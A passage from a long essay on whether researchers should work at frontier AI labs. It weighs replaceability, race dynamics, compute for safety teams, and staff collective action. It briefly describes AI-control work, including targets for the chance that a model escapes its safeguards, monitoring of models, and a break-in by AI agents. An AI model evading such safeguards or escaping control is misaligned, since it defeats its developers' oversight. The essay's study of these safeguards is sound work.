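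MacAskill applies the same comparison to harm. If Sophie became an engineer at a petrochemical company, she would contribute to climate change, but so would the engineer hired in her place. As long as she causes no more emissions than that person would, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. She might even cause fewer emissions, because she cares about them and, he assumes, a typical petroleum engineer does not.

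This defence works only if she does no more harm than her replacement would. That condition is hard for a talented researcher at an AI lab to meet, because the person a lab prefers to every other applicant may also be better at making its models more powerful. MacAskill points to Oskar Schindler, who ran his factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have. But a lab researcher who deliberately worked less efficiently would be deceiving colleagues every day, like Glover's scientist.

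Not everyone accepts that the comparison with a replacement settles the matter. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If George refuses, someone far more zealous about the work will take his place. Williams thinks George's deep commitments still give him a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill replies that some commitments rest on a mistake. If a person opposes an industry because of the harm it does, and working there would reduce that harm, refusing the job doesn't serve the commitment. This reply is weaker for someone who believes that building the product is wrong in itself.

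The idea of replaceability had its greatest influence through the charity 80,000 Hours, which later decided that it had oversimplified the idea. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), the charity apologised for sometimes suggesting that the direct impact of a job is typically close to zero, and for using this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. A person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but nobody knows by how much, and even half of a large harm is still a large harm. Most moral theories that don't judge acts only by their results also hold that it is wrong to shoot someone just before a hitman would have done so.

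80,000 Hours gives three reasons why replaceability may be low. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary. The best candidate may be much better than the next. And the person who would otherwise have taken the job is free to do good work elsewhere. It advises job seekers to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

The third reason comes from a problem that Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls the Iteration Effect. Comparing a person with one replacement ignores that the replacement would have left another job, which someone else would then fill, and so on. Suppose a researcher would do safety work worth 10 units at a lab, and the runner-up would do work worth 8. The simple gain from the researcher taking the job is 2 units. The runner-up then goes to a nonprofit and does work worth 5 units, where a third person would have done work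 worth 4, so the gain rises to 3 units. But the researcher has also given up another job, and if their work there would have been worth 4 units, the move results in a net loss of 1 unit.

The chain has a different effect when the job is to make models more powerful. If the runner-up goes to a rival lab, the industry has gained a researcher. Someone who was easy to replace at one company may therefore still have sped up the race between companies.

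### From 20% to 20.01%

One reader replied to Rogero that he was being selectively fatalistic. If the labs have even a 20% chance of building safe superintelligence, a motivated person who joined might raise it, and raising it to 20.01% would be a great achievement for one person. That is an increase of one chance in 10,000. If failure would kill the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the increase would save about 800,000 lives in expectation, even though the researcher would almost certainly make no difference to the outcome.

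That figure depends on the 0.01 points, which nobody has measured. If their efforts simply added up, a thousand people who each contributed that much would raise the chance from 20% to 30%. If a thousand safety researchers could raise it by only one point in total, each would contribute 0.001 points, and the result would fall to 80,000 lives. Budolfson's argument is a reason to treat even this average with caution, because an extra researcher may join when the decisions that matter are far from any tipping point.

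Accounting for a possible replacement reduces the figure further. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the lab would otherwise have hired someone who added 0.008 points, and a 25% chance that it would have left the post empty. Without the researcher, the expected gain would have been 0.75 × 0.008 = 0.006 points. The researcher therefore adds 0.004 points instead of 0.01, which reduces the figure from 800,000 lives to 320,000.

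So far the example assumes that the hire has no effect on speed. Another reader replied that researchers outside the labs might have much better odds of solving the problem if they had enough time, so even a slight acceleration could lower the chance of a good outcome by more than the hire raises it. Suppose that an extra year before superintelligence would raise that chance by 2 points. Each day lost would lower it by about 0.0055 points, so bringing the date forward by 1.8 days would cancel the researcher's 0.01-point contribution.

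The table gives the break-even point for three values of an extra year. In the last column, a replacement is assumed to speed up the lab just as much, so the researcher affects the pace only in the 25% of cases where the post would have stayed empty.

| Value of an extra year | Speed-up that cancels the benefit, ignoring the replacement | Allowing for the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.8 days | 2.9 days |
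| 5 points | 0.7 days | 1.2 days |
| 10 points | 0.4 days | 0.6 days |

If someone else would have taken the job, it is less valuable but easier to justify, because on these numbers the harm falls by 75% and the benefit by only 60%. This advantage disappears if the rejected candidate joins a rival lab and speeds up its work instead.

For comparison, if a lab has 1,000 equally productive researchers and one of them spends three years only on making models more capable, that person contributes about 1.1 days of the lab's progress. A safety researcher whose work is useful for capabilities a tenth of the time would contribute about 0.1 days, which is below every figure in the table. If half of the work were useful for capabilities, the contribution would be about 0.55 days. The job would then be harmful in the bottom row if the replacement is ignored, and close to neutral otherwise.

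These sums assume that one lab's progress determines when the whole industry reaches superintelligence. The real effect on the date would be smaller if a rival would get there at the same time anyway, and larger if the rival responded by racing harder. The example can't show whether a particular job is good, but it does show that people who agree about the size of the benefit can disagree about the job because they value time differently or disagree about how much safety research helps a lab scale up.

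### "Better us than someone else"

Companies, like the engineer, argue that if someone is going to build very powerful AI, it should be the developer that takes the risks most seriously. But while a job that one person refuses usually stays open for the next applicant, the number of frontier labs isn't fixed, so if Anthropic had never existed, there would have been no vacancy for another company to fill. In Gan's model, adding a third lab makes a catastrophe much more likely, so a new lab has to be much safer than the existing ones to offset the risk it adds by entering.

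Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so a defender could say they only moved talent that would otherwise have strengthened a rival. That is a better comparison, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, dividing the same resources among more firms also pushes them towards speed. The case for a safer company therefore depends on how much better it behaves than its rivals and whether it improves them.

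Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 because he believed its founders understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He still thinks the company selects altruistic people. But he argues in his letter that if employees think their own company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and it becomes easier to justify compromising on safety to protect the lead.

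RogerDearnaley's illustrative odds of things going right are 80% if the company gets there first and 60% if a rival does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall chance is 70%. Suppose a precaution would cut the company's chance of winning from 50% to 40%. To keep the overall chance at 70%, it would have to raise the odds of things going right if the company wins from 80% to 85%, because 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 60 = 70.

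If the leaders thought a rival had a 75% chance of getting things right, the same precaution would have to add only 1.25 points. If they trusted the rival as much as themselves, any improvement would justify it. The improvement a company requires from a safety measure that could put it behind therefore rises in proportion to how much less it trusts its competitors than itself. A rival with an equally high opinion of itself would require the same improvement and reject the same precautions.

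Zarkesh gives the example of zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company keeps no record of what business customers do with its models. Anthropic decided to end it and then reversed the decision, and he attributes the reversal to competitive pressure. Another of his examples is the withdrawn promise to pause. Both fit his explanation, but a simpler one fits equally well, that the company cared only about revenue and wanted to keep its business customers happy. His account differs in claiming that well-meaning staff approve of such decisions, and the evidence for that is mainly his own experience.

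He describes the same bias in individuals, including himself. People who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm, and he says he didn't recognise the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. People who resign can be biased too, because they have a motive to believe that resigning was right.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" answers the charge that a careful company only adds another competitor. If Anthropic adopts a good practice and the other labs copy it to avoid losing recruits, Anthropic has done something an ordinary competitor in its place would not have done. The best example is its 2023 scaling policy, which two rivals apparently imitated. Zarkesh accepts part of this defence. He credits Anthropic for its precedents and research, for working with politicians on regulation, and for doing an enormous amount to make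 people aware of the risks. He also agrees that a strong competitive position is valuable because it lets a company influence the rest of the industry.

If copying is common, though, Anthropic should be more willing to accept precautions that slow it down. In the example above, suppose rivals copy the precaution well enough to gain half as much from it as Anthropic does. The required improvement then falls from 5 points to about 2.9, even if Anthropic's chance of winning still drops to 40%. If rivals also slowed down as much as Anthropic did, its chance of winning might not drop at all. A company that believes in the race to the top should therefore set a fairly low bar for accepting precautions. If Anthropic's bar was as high as Zarkesh remembers, its leaders probably didn't expect competitors to copy precautions that would slow them down.

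The race to the top is most likely to spread practices that are easy to adopt and easy to see, which leaves out much of what premise 1 is about. Publishing a policy takes little effort and impresses recruits, whereas delaying a model gives rivals time to catch up.

Zarkesh worries most about how this will affect negotiations over pace. Every limit suits some labs better than others, and there are reasonable arguments against all of them. He regards OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores as an act of good faith, but notes that OpenAI may expect a limit based on them to favour it. People who believe the world is safer when Anthropic leads may find it very hard to support any limit that would end that lead, and even they may be unable to tell their technical objections from their competitive ones. He dedicated the letter to his former colleagues and asked them to question some of the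 beliefs that had brought the company this far. That request would have little point if the staff's beliefs did not affect what the company did.

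## Decisions that competition leaves open

Safety precautions range from a weekend of extra testing to a six-month halt, and not all of them set a lab back enough for rivals or investors to punish it. Premise 4 of the objection, that an insider has no consequential choices to make, would follow if every decision that mattered for safety set the lab back that much.

### What a precaution costs in days

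Precautions take time, computing power and staff, which are easier to compare when converted into days of lost progress. If research progress is proportional to computing power, a lab that uses 3% of its compute for safety for a year loses at most 11 days of progress (3% of 365). The loss is smaller if the last few per cent of its chips would have contributed less than the rest. The table shows the same calculation for a lab with a three-month lead.

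| Precaution | Most it can cost | Share of the lead | Type of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a release for one more test | 2 days | 2% | Nearly free |
| Discard three days of faulty training | 3 days | 3% | Nearly free |
| Give 1% of compute to safety for a year | 4 days | 4% | Nearly free |
| Give 3% of compute to safety for a year | 11 days | 12% | Affordable |
| Keep a new model out of capabilities research for two weeks | 14 days | 15% | Affordable |
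| Start a training run six weeks late | 42 days | 46% | Affordable |
| Give 20% of compute to safety for a year | 73 days | 80% | Position-losing, or close to it |
| Stop for six months | 183 days | 200% | Position-losing |

Which decisions competition leaves open is a matter of judgement and depends on the lab's spare resources. A delay that Anthropic could absorb in November might ruin a lab that was short of cash.

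Competition strongly constrains the decisions at the bottom of the table. No leading lab has taken a six-month pause, and Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause alone.

Leaders have more freedom over decisions that do little harm to their company's competitive position, and they use it differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. The two companies were each other's closest rivals, and both were preparing to go public. Anthropic soon disclosed that it had also paused some training environments, so the companies differed less than they first appeared to, but each was plainly exercising judgement.

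OpenAI had made a smaller decision of this kind a month earlier. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a few staff were using a model built for long-running tasks when it began to fail in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Customers didn't have the model, so OpenAI lost no sales by pausing.

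Competition explains very little about decisions that barely affect a lab's position in the race. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model although some of its expert testers had said that its behaviour felt "off", and it later called the release "the wrong call", according to NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. Spending a few days investigating the complaint would have set the company back very little. The article also reports that employees in the industry face ever shorter timelines and feel they can't let themselves fall behind. If so, people may treat decisions as competitive when they are too small to affect the race, and a colleague who points this out can change the result without asking the company to give anything up.

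The delays from small precautions add up. A lab that adopted 45 precautions, each of which took two days, would use up its three-month lead. A manager might therefore refuse a thirtieth precaution because of the 29 already adopted, and an insider who wins approval for one may displace another. This is a reason to choose precautions carefully, and someone on the staff has to make that choice.

### Ten people at a careless company

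In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) considers how much insiders could do with almost no support. He works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to limit the damage AI systems could do if their aims differ from their developers'. At the strictest of the several levels of caution he compares, a developer would aim for less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if the model were trying hard to evade the safeguards. He doubts that labs will meet this standard under competitive pressure.

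He therefore imagines a rushed company that does not take the danger seriously. Its leaders occasionally talk about AI risk, but only ten employees are really worried that a model might act against its developers. Like many start-ups, the company lets people work without asking for much permission, so the ten have some freedom. They have very little political capital, but the company keeps them because letting them work is easier than firing them.

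Shlegeris thinks the ten could collect concrete evidence of danger, install safeguards, and do research aimed at making models more trustworthy. The safeguards would have to use few resources; he sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's compute. They would also have to leave colleagues' work almost undisturbed, because the company would remove anything that got in people's way. They could still be complicated if the ten handled the complicated parts themselves.

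He thinks that on these terms ten people are much better than none and could substantially reduce the risk from the company. If he is right, premise 4 is false even at a lab whose leaders would never accept a costly delay. Several commenters on the post thought he was too optimistic.

One commenter, drawing on experience at Google, thought there were "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody else's work harder, since even a request for information interrupts someone. Another agreed that busy teams leave a system alone once it just about works, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. The first commenter made an exception for checking records of staff's model use afterward, especially if the company also learned something it wanted to know from them. Shlegeris replied that he was mostly thinking of models used inside the company,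 and that Google's products run on more complicated systems than most.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the commenter's point. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company required research teams to move their work to more secure systems. Until the move was done, people were "unable to proceed with their workloads", said Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Ten employees without authority could not have imposed that. They might have been able to run some of the monitoring that OpenAI expanded at the same time, at least until an alarm required someone to stop a colleague's job.

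The 3% figure also drew objections. Ten people in a company of 1,000 researchers are 1% of the staff, so 1% of the compute is a natural starting point. The commenter with experience at Google would go lower, to perhaps 0.3%, because safety work needs less compute than building models and a careless company would consider it less useful than other research. The person who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise the number to 3% replied that the team could get more compute than its headcount suggests, because many of its projects would be obviously reasonable and justifiable on several grounds.

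Three per cent would be expensive, at roughly $93 million a month on the SpaceXAI contract alone, which will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month. At 0.3%, the cost falls to about $9 million a month, and the lost progress is about one day a year. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the commenter who proposed 0.3% thought that was enough for useful safety work.

Another objection is that a company may keep its teams apart to prevent leaks, so that the ten cannot inspect a risky project themselves and must find an ally inside each team. According to one reply, this can happen without anyone intending it, because information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people. A company might also confine its most advanced work to a small trusted group, or decide that people who worry about misaligned models are troublesome and stop hiring them. Any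 of these would hinder the ten more than a small compute budget would, since they cannot add safeguards to a project they don't know exists.

Some commenters said that a carefully chosen group might achieve something, but that ten AI safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't. Shlegeris largely conceded the point, writing that at least some of the ten would need a degree of hustle and political skill that is unusual, though not absent, among people in the field. This narrows his claim considerably, because an excellent scientist who dislikes office politics may have much less effect at such a company than a less distinguished colleague who can persuade an engineering manager.

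Someone also asked whether the argument means that fewer people should resign from labs over safety. Shlegeris said that he usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, depending on the person's skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would try to install reasonable safeguards that one more adds much less. Most of the people he knew who had left a lab because it wasn't cautious enough had found working there very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere.

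Their departures could be evidence against him. One commenter argued that people who knew a company well and concluded they could do little there were probably right. This inference is fair, but weak if they left because the work was miserable, since Shlegeris is asking what somebody willing to put up with that could achieve.

### How much compute and staff labs have given to safety

OpenAI's superalignment team is a test of these claims under far better conditions than Shlegeris describes. It had about 25 members and a company co-founder as joint leader, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

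OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of the compute the company had in July 2023, not of what it would later acquire. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year after the announcement, and the 2023 stock provided 1 unit of computing in the first year, the company would have 15 units over the four years (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). The wording could mean 0.2 units in total, which is 1.3% of that, or 0.2 units every year, which is 5.3%. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to one source, nobody ever told the team which was meant, or whether most of the compute would arrive only in the fourth year.

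According to Kahn's six sources, the team received much less than 20% under any interpretation. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter and let researchers ask for more chips in between, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the *New Yorker* that it had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI #16*). One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Team members believed that the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

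If 25 people had 1% to 2%, ten people at the same rate would have 0.4% to 0.8%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI was smaller then, but it falls between the commenters' estimates of 0.3% and 1% and well below Shlegeris's 3%. The team of 25 also got its share after a public pledge, which Shlegeris's ten would not have.

OpenAI's leaders promised chips to the team that Jan Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, then declined to keep the promise. Competition was probably part of the reason, because chips given to the team were not available for products. Leike said the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". When he complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

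Internal politics mattered too. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for compute, and that the problem grew worse after he voted to dismiss Altman and stopped coming to work. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start. If most of them are right, a single well-placed person affected how much safety research the company did, and the research suffered when he stopped arguing for it. This supports the commenters who said it matters a great deal who the ten are. It also counts against premise 4, though a newcomer without Sutskever's standing can take little reassurance from it.

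Teams outside safety were short of compute too. Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 over the need to improve ChatGPT after Google released a stronger model. By early 2026, OpenAI researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports, citing people close to the company, that those working on anything other than language models often received too little or nothing. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still took most of the company's compute. Greg Brockman has said that OpenAI won't have enough compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. A team's request for a fixed share of chips is therefore the hardest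 for its employer to grant.

Yet a few months later OpenAI accepted a large, continuing compute overhead for monitoring its own models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, puts it at about 20% of the compute used by the monitored activity, not of all the company's compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended the monitoring in August to all use of Astra with tools. If the monitored activity took 30% of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add 6% to the company's total compute use, which would still be several times what the superalignment team had.

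The Hugging Face break-in and the worrying tests of Astra came between the two decisions. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), but agreed that the incident had shown how urgent they were. Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, had already told a conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as Fortune (2026) reported in early August. The incident and the results of the tests, which employees carried out, seem to have made leaders willing to accept slower research.

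The monitoring also protects OpenAI from another embarrassing and possibly illegal break-in just before it sells shares, whereas the superalignment team was working on systems that didn't exist yet. A lab's leaders will more readily fund a safeguard against an accident that could hurt the company this year than research whose benefits may arrive in five years and go mostly to other people. An insider may therefore have more influence by showing how a distant danger is already causing small failures than by arguing from the distant danger alone.

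OpenAI's staffing changes were less consistent. The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July, within weeks of the break-in, the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* adds that senior staff on separate teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk, and that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team still exists. Whichever account is right, no rival's product determined where OpenAI placed these staff.

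In the summer, after an incident, Anthropic's leaders moved product engineers to security work. In the autumn, they moved technical staff to safety work, though no incident had prompted it. Ordinary employees did not order these transfers, but each one put more people in jobs where they make small decisions about safeguards every day.

### Ways round the cost

A precaution that improves the product doesn't put the lab at a competitive disadvantage. One reply to Shlegeris suggested that the ten look for such safety measures, for example ones that catch users tricking a model into breaking its rules.

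OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes an example from August 2025. Refusal-based training teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, which works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. A question about the energy needed to ignite a firework could come from a pupil with a school project or from someone building a bomb. The newer method, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, focuses on the content of the answer and trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. OpenAI says this made the model both safer and more useful than refusal training did, but that is its own assessment, and it had a commercial reason to want the method to work.

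If a precaution helps to sell the product, someone else at the lab would probably have developed it eventually, so a safety researcher may only bring it forward by some months. Such work can also speed up the race, as Rogero argues about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Commercial demand also leaves some dangers unaddressed, because customers have little reason to pay for precautions around a model that only the lab's own staff are using. OpenAI found the failures of July 2026 during this kind of internal use.

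An insider can also do research that other labs adopt. Suppose three labs each have a 10% chance of a serious accident, independently of one another, and a new technique cuts that to 9%. If one lab uses it, the chance of at least one accident falls from 27.1% to 26.3%. If all three use it, the chance falls to 24.6%, about three times the improvement. The technique may delay each lab by a few days, but if all of them use it, none loses ground to the others.

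OpenAI said in 2023 that it would share the results of its superalignment work widely and that it considered the safety of other companies' models an important part of that work. That December, the team published experiments in which a less powerful model helped to control a more powerful one, although Kahn's source said that a shortage of compute had prevented more ambitious work. The publication is evidence that a team short of compute can produce something other labs can use, but not that it can solve the problem OpenAI had set it.

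Shlegeris expects that, when the danger is greatest, many more worried people will be outside a careless company than inside it. He wants the outsiders to prepare techniques that a small team could install on a low budget. Outsiders also have more freedom to publish, since a careless lab may suppress evidence that its own models are dangerous. The lab may also distrust evidence from elsewhere, however. Someone at the lab still has to fit a published technique to the company's systems and persuade colleagues to leave it switched on, which is a reason to want a few concerned people at every major developer, even if its leaders care little about the danger.

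## What staff can do together that one researcher cannot

Ten worried people at a careless company can install cheap safeguards, but they can't make its leaders accept an expensive one. Several hundred might be able to, because a lab can replace one researcher within months, but losing a large part of its staff could delay it as much as the pause they were asking for. The objection that race dynamics and investor pressure leave insiders with little influence could therefore be right about one researcher but wrong about a group.

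### Why a race gives employees leverage

Demand for leading AI researchers far exceeded supply in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). That summer Meta was offering $100 million, and Amodei said he was proud of the Anthropic staff who refused (Fortune, 2025). The Next Web adds that departures interrupt projects and make labs pay twice for people from the same small pool.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named two ways a dissatisfied member of an organisation can respond, *exit* (leaving) and *voice* (trying to change the organisation by complaining or arguing). Hirschman thought leaders listen more to people who could leave. But he also saw that easy exit can weaken voice, because those who care most about quality often go first.

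Suppose two labs each have 1,000 equally productive researchers and need six months to replace anyone who leaves. One departure sets a lab back by a thousandth of six months' progress, or a little over four hours. If the researcher joins the other lab, that lab gains the same amount, so the gap between them shifts by about nine hours. The table shows how many people would have to leave to delay the lab as much as some of the precautions in the previous section would.

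| Precaution | Most it can cost | Departures with the same effect, if leavers join the rival | If they leave the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a release for one more test | 2 days | 6 | 11 |
| Keep a new model out of capabilities research for two weeks | 14 days | 39 | 77 |
| Start a training run six weeks late | 42 days | 115 | 230 |
| Stop for six months | 183 days | 500 | 1,000 |

If a rival hires the staff who leave, half as many people are needed for a threat to leave to work, so the race gives staff more leverage even as it limits the lab's freedom. The figures are based on the assumption that leaders care only about their position in the race and believe the threat. But a few senior people may matter more than fifty others, and leaders may refuse a request that is easy to grant because they expect more to follow.

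Researchers hurt their employer most by moving to a rival, but this does little to slow the industry. If two labs have 2,000 researchers between them and 50 move from one to the other, the total stays the same and progress hardly changes. If the 50 leave the field instead, the labs lose 2.5% of their researchers until they find replacements. A threat to join a less careful rival is also hard to believe from people worried about safety, so leaving the field (the last column) is often their realistic threat.

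The exception is a move to a lab that the researcher trusts more. Jan Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, criticising his former employer for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. His move shifted expertise towards the company he thought more careful, though he remained in the race. Contracts can reduce this kind of leverage. Fortune reported that Google DeepMind was barring some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months. In the example, such a ban would keep the rival from gaining anything while the first lab found replacements.

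Staff also have to know that others will act with them. A researcher who would resign if 200 colleagues did has no safe way to find out which colleagues would. OpenAI's employees solved this problem within days in November 2023, when nearly all of them signed the letter threatening to leave, a larger share than the table requires for a six-month halt. But they were trying to bring back a chief executive rather than obtain a safety precaution, and many of them had shares to sell. If Zarkesh is right that Anthropic's staff believe the world is safer with their company ahead, few of them are likely to threaten to set it back.

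### What a recruit's reasons are worth

Job candidates can also put pressure on a lab, and they risk much less than its staff. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on this, since recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. Employers usually have to guess why a candidate refused, so when recruits give this reason, a company learns that it is losing them because it lacks the practice.

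Suppose a rival lab loses $5 million for each candidate who turns it down, and 20 candidates a year say they declined because it lacks a particular practice. If all 20 would have accepted had the lab adopted the practice, adopting it is worth $100 million a year. If only a quarter would have, it is worth $25 million. A practice that costs $10 million a year is worth adopting in either case, but one that costs $50 million pays off only if at least half of the candidates are sincere. Recruitment should therefore spread cheap practices even when many candidates are insincere, but expensive ones only when most are sincere.

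Mowshowitz doubts that every candidate's stated reason is sincere, and candidates do have a motive to exaggerate. Axios reports in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) that Anthropic has always held a culture interview, and that some candidates spend thousands of dollars on private coaching or mock interviews for jobs at AI companies. Eastern Eye reports that Amodei has questioned whether some recruits come for the money and not the mission.

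A rival lab can judge candidates' motives by what they gave up instead of what they said. Turning down a much better offer is stronger evidence of concern for safety than accepting the highest offer and then mentioning safety. This test is imperfect, because Anthropic's value has risen many times over since 2025, so an employee who refused Meta may simply have made a good investment.

The main evidence that rivals respond in this way is Amodei's account, which favours his company. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival labs don't prove that Anthropic caused them, because the companies faced the same regulatory pressure. The case would be stronger if a rival's managers confirmed that they had changed a practice because candidates kept citing it.

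### Google staff and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department began Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied technology for it. Many employees learned of the contract early in 2018, and that April they sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war". More than 4,000 employees, roughly one in twenty, eventually signed it, and about a dozen resigned.

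On 1 June Google told employees that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Within a week Pichai published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. That October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. Google also lacked some of the security approvals the contract required.

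There is good evidence that the staff caused the first of these decisions. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, reportedly told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company, and no other explanation was as strong. The concession also cost Google little, since the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first and the company's annual revenue was above $100 billion.

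The protest by Google's employees changed what their own company did, but it did not stop the project. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir, a data-analysis company, and still got its software.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote at the time that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. By then the staff were in a weaker position. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed dozens of people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Like Anthropic's promise to pause alone, the pledge was a company policy that nobody outside the company could enforce.

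Staff at rival companies have since tried acting together. In 2026, Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the Defense Department that Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees then signed a joint letter. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, they argued that officials were trying to divide the companies by using the fear that a competitor would give in, and that this works only "if none of us know where the others stand". A joint refusal would remove the main weakness of the Maven protest if enough people at every possible contractor took part.

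### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier* drew signatories from much more of the industry, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its organisers published it on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a launch-day copy. By 2 August there were 1,324, by Willison's count. Amodei and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, both signed.

The signatories asked for government help in developing tools that would make a later slowdown possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

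Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and a chief executive had signed it. The letter therefore can't show that staff can overrule their leaders, but it does show that employees and executives at competing companies could agree on a public request to the government.

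That agreement was possible partly because the request was modest. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes signatories who disagreed about what should come next. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, praises the wording for letting people sign without deciding whether it is time to slow down. A stricter demand would have put more pressure on the labs but probably attracted fewer signatures.

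John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI lab Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that people know something, know that others know it, and so on. A researcher who privately favours a slowdown may keep quiet if they think they are alone. After the letter, they could see the names of hundreds of people with similar concerns, including some in their own company. This makes later collective action easier even if the letter changes no policy.

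After the letter appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted some training in August, and Amodei called for a slower pace in September. This timing is weak evidence that the letter caused these events. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a week before the letter, and its August pause dealt with weaknesses the attack had exposed. Anthropic had called in early June for a coordinated way to pause. The alarming advances of that summer could have separately prompted the letter, the pauses and the executives' statements.

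The signatories addressed their request to the government, which was slower to agree. In mid-September President Trump was still saying that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the US needed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a pretraining researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September and said he was leaving the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He had moved there from OpenAI in May because he thought it was more open about safety. Before leaving, he raised his worries with his bosses and considered a safety role, but he said that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race" (Mint, *Who is Jacob Coxon?*).

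Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving two months before any of it would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, so his testimony is about where he thought competitive pressure was leading and reveals no particular misconduct. He rejects the label of whistleblower because he was repeating in public what researchers already said in private.

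Hirschman noticed that leaving works differently when an organisation's output affects everyone. A dissatisfied customer can escape a bad product by buying another, but a researcher who fears a dangerous AI model is no safer after resigning. The remaining reason to leave is to oppose the organisation from outside. In his resignation statement, Coxon asked other lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the statement in full.

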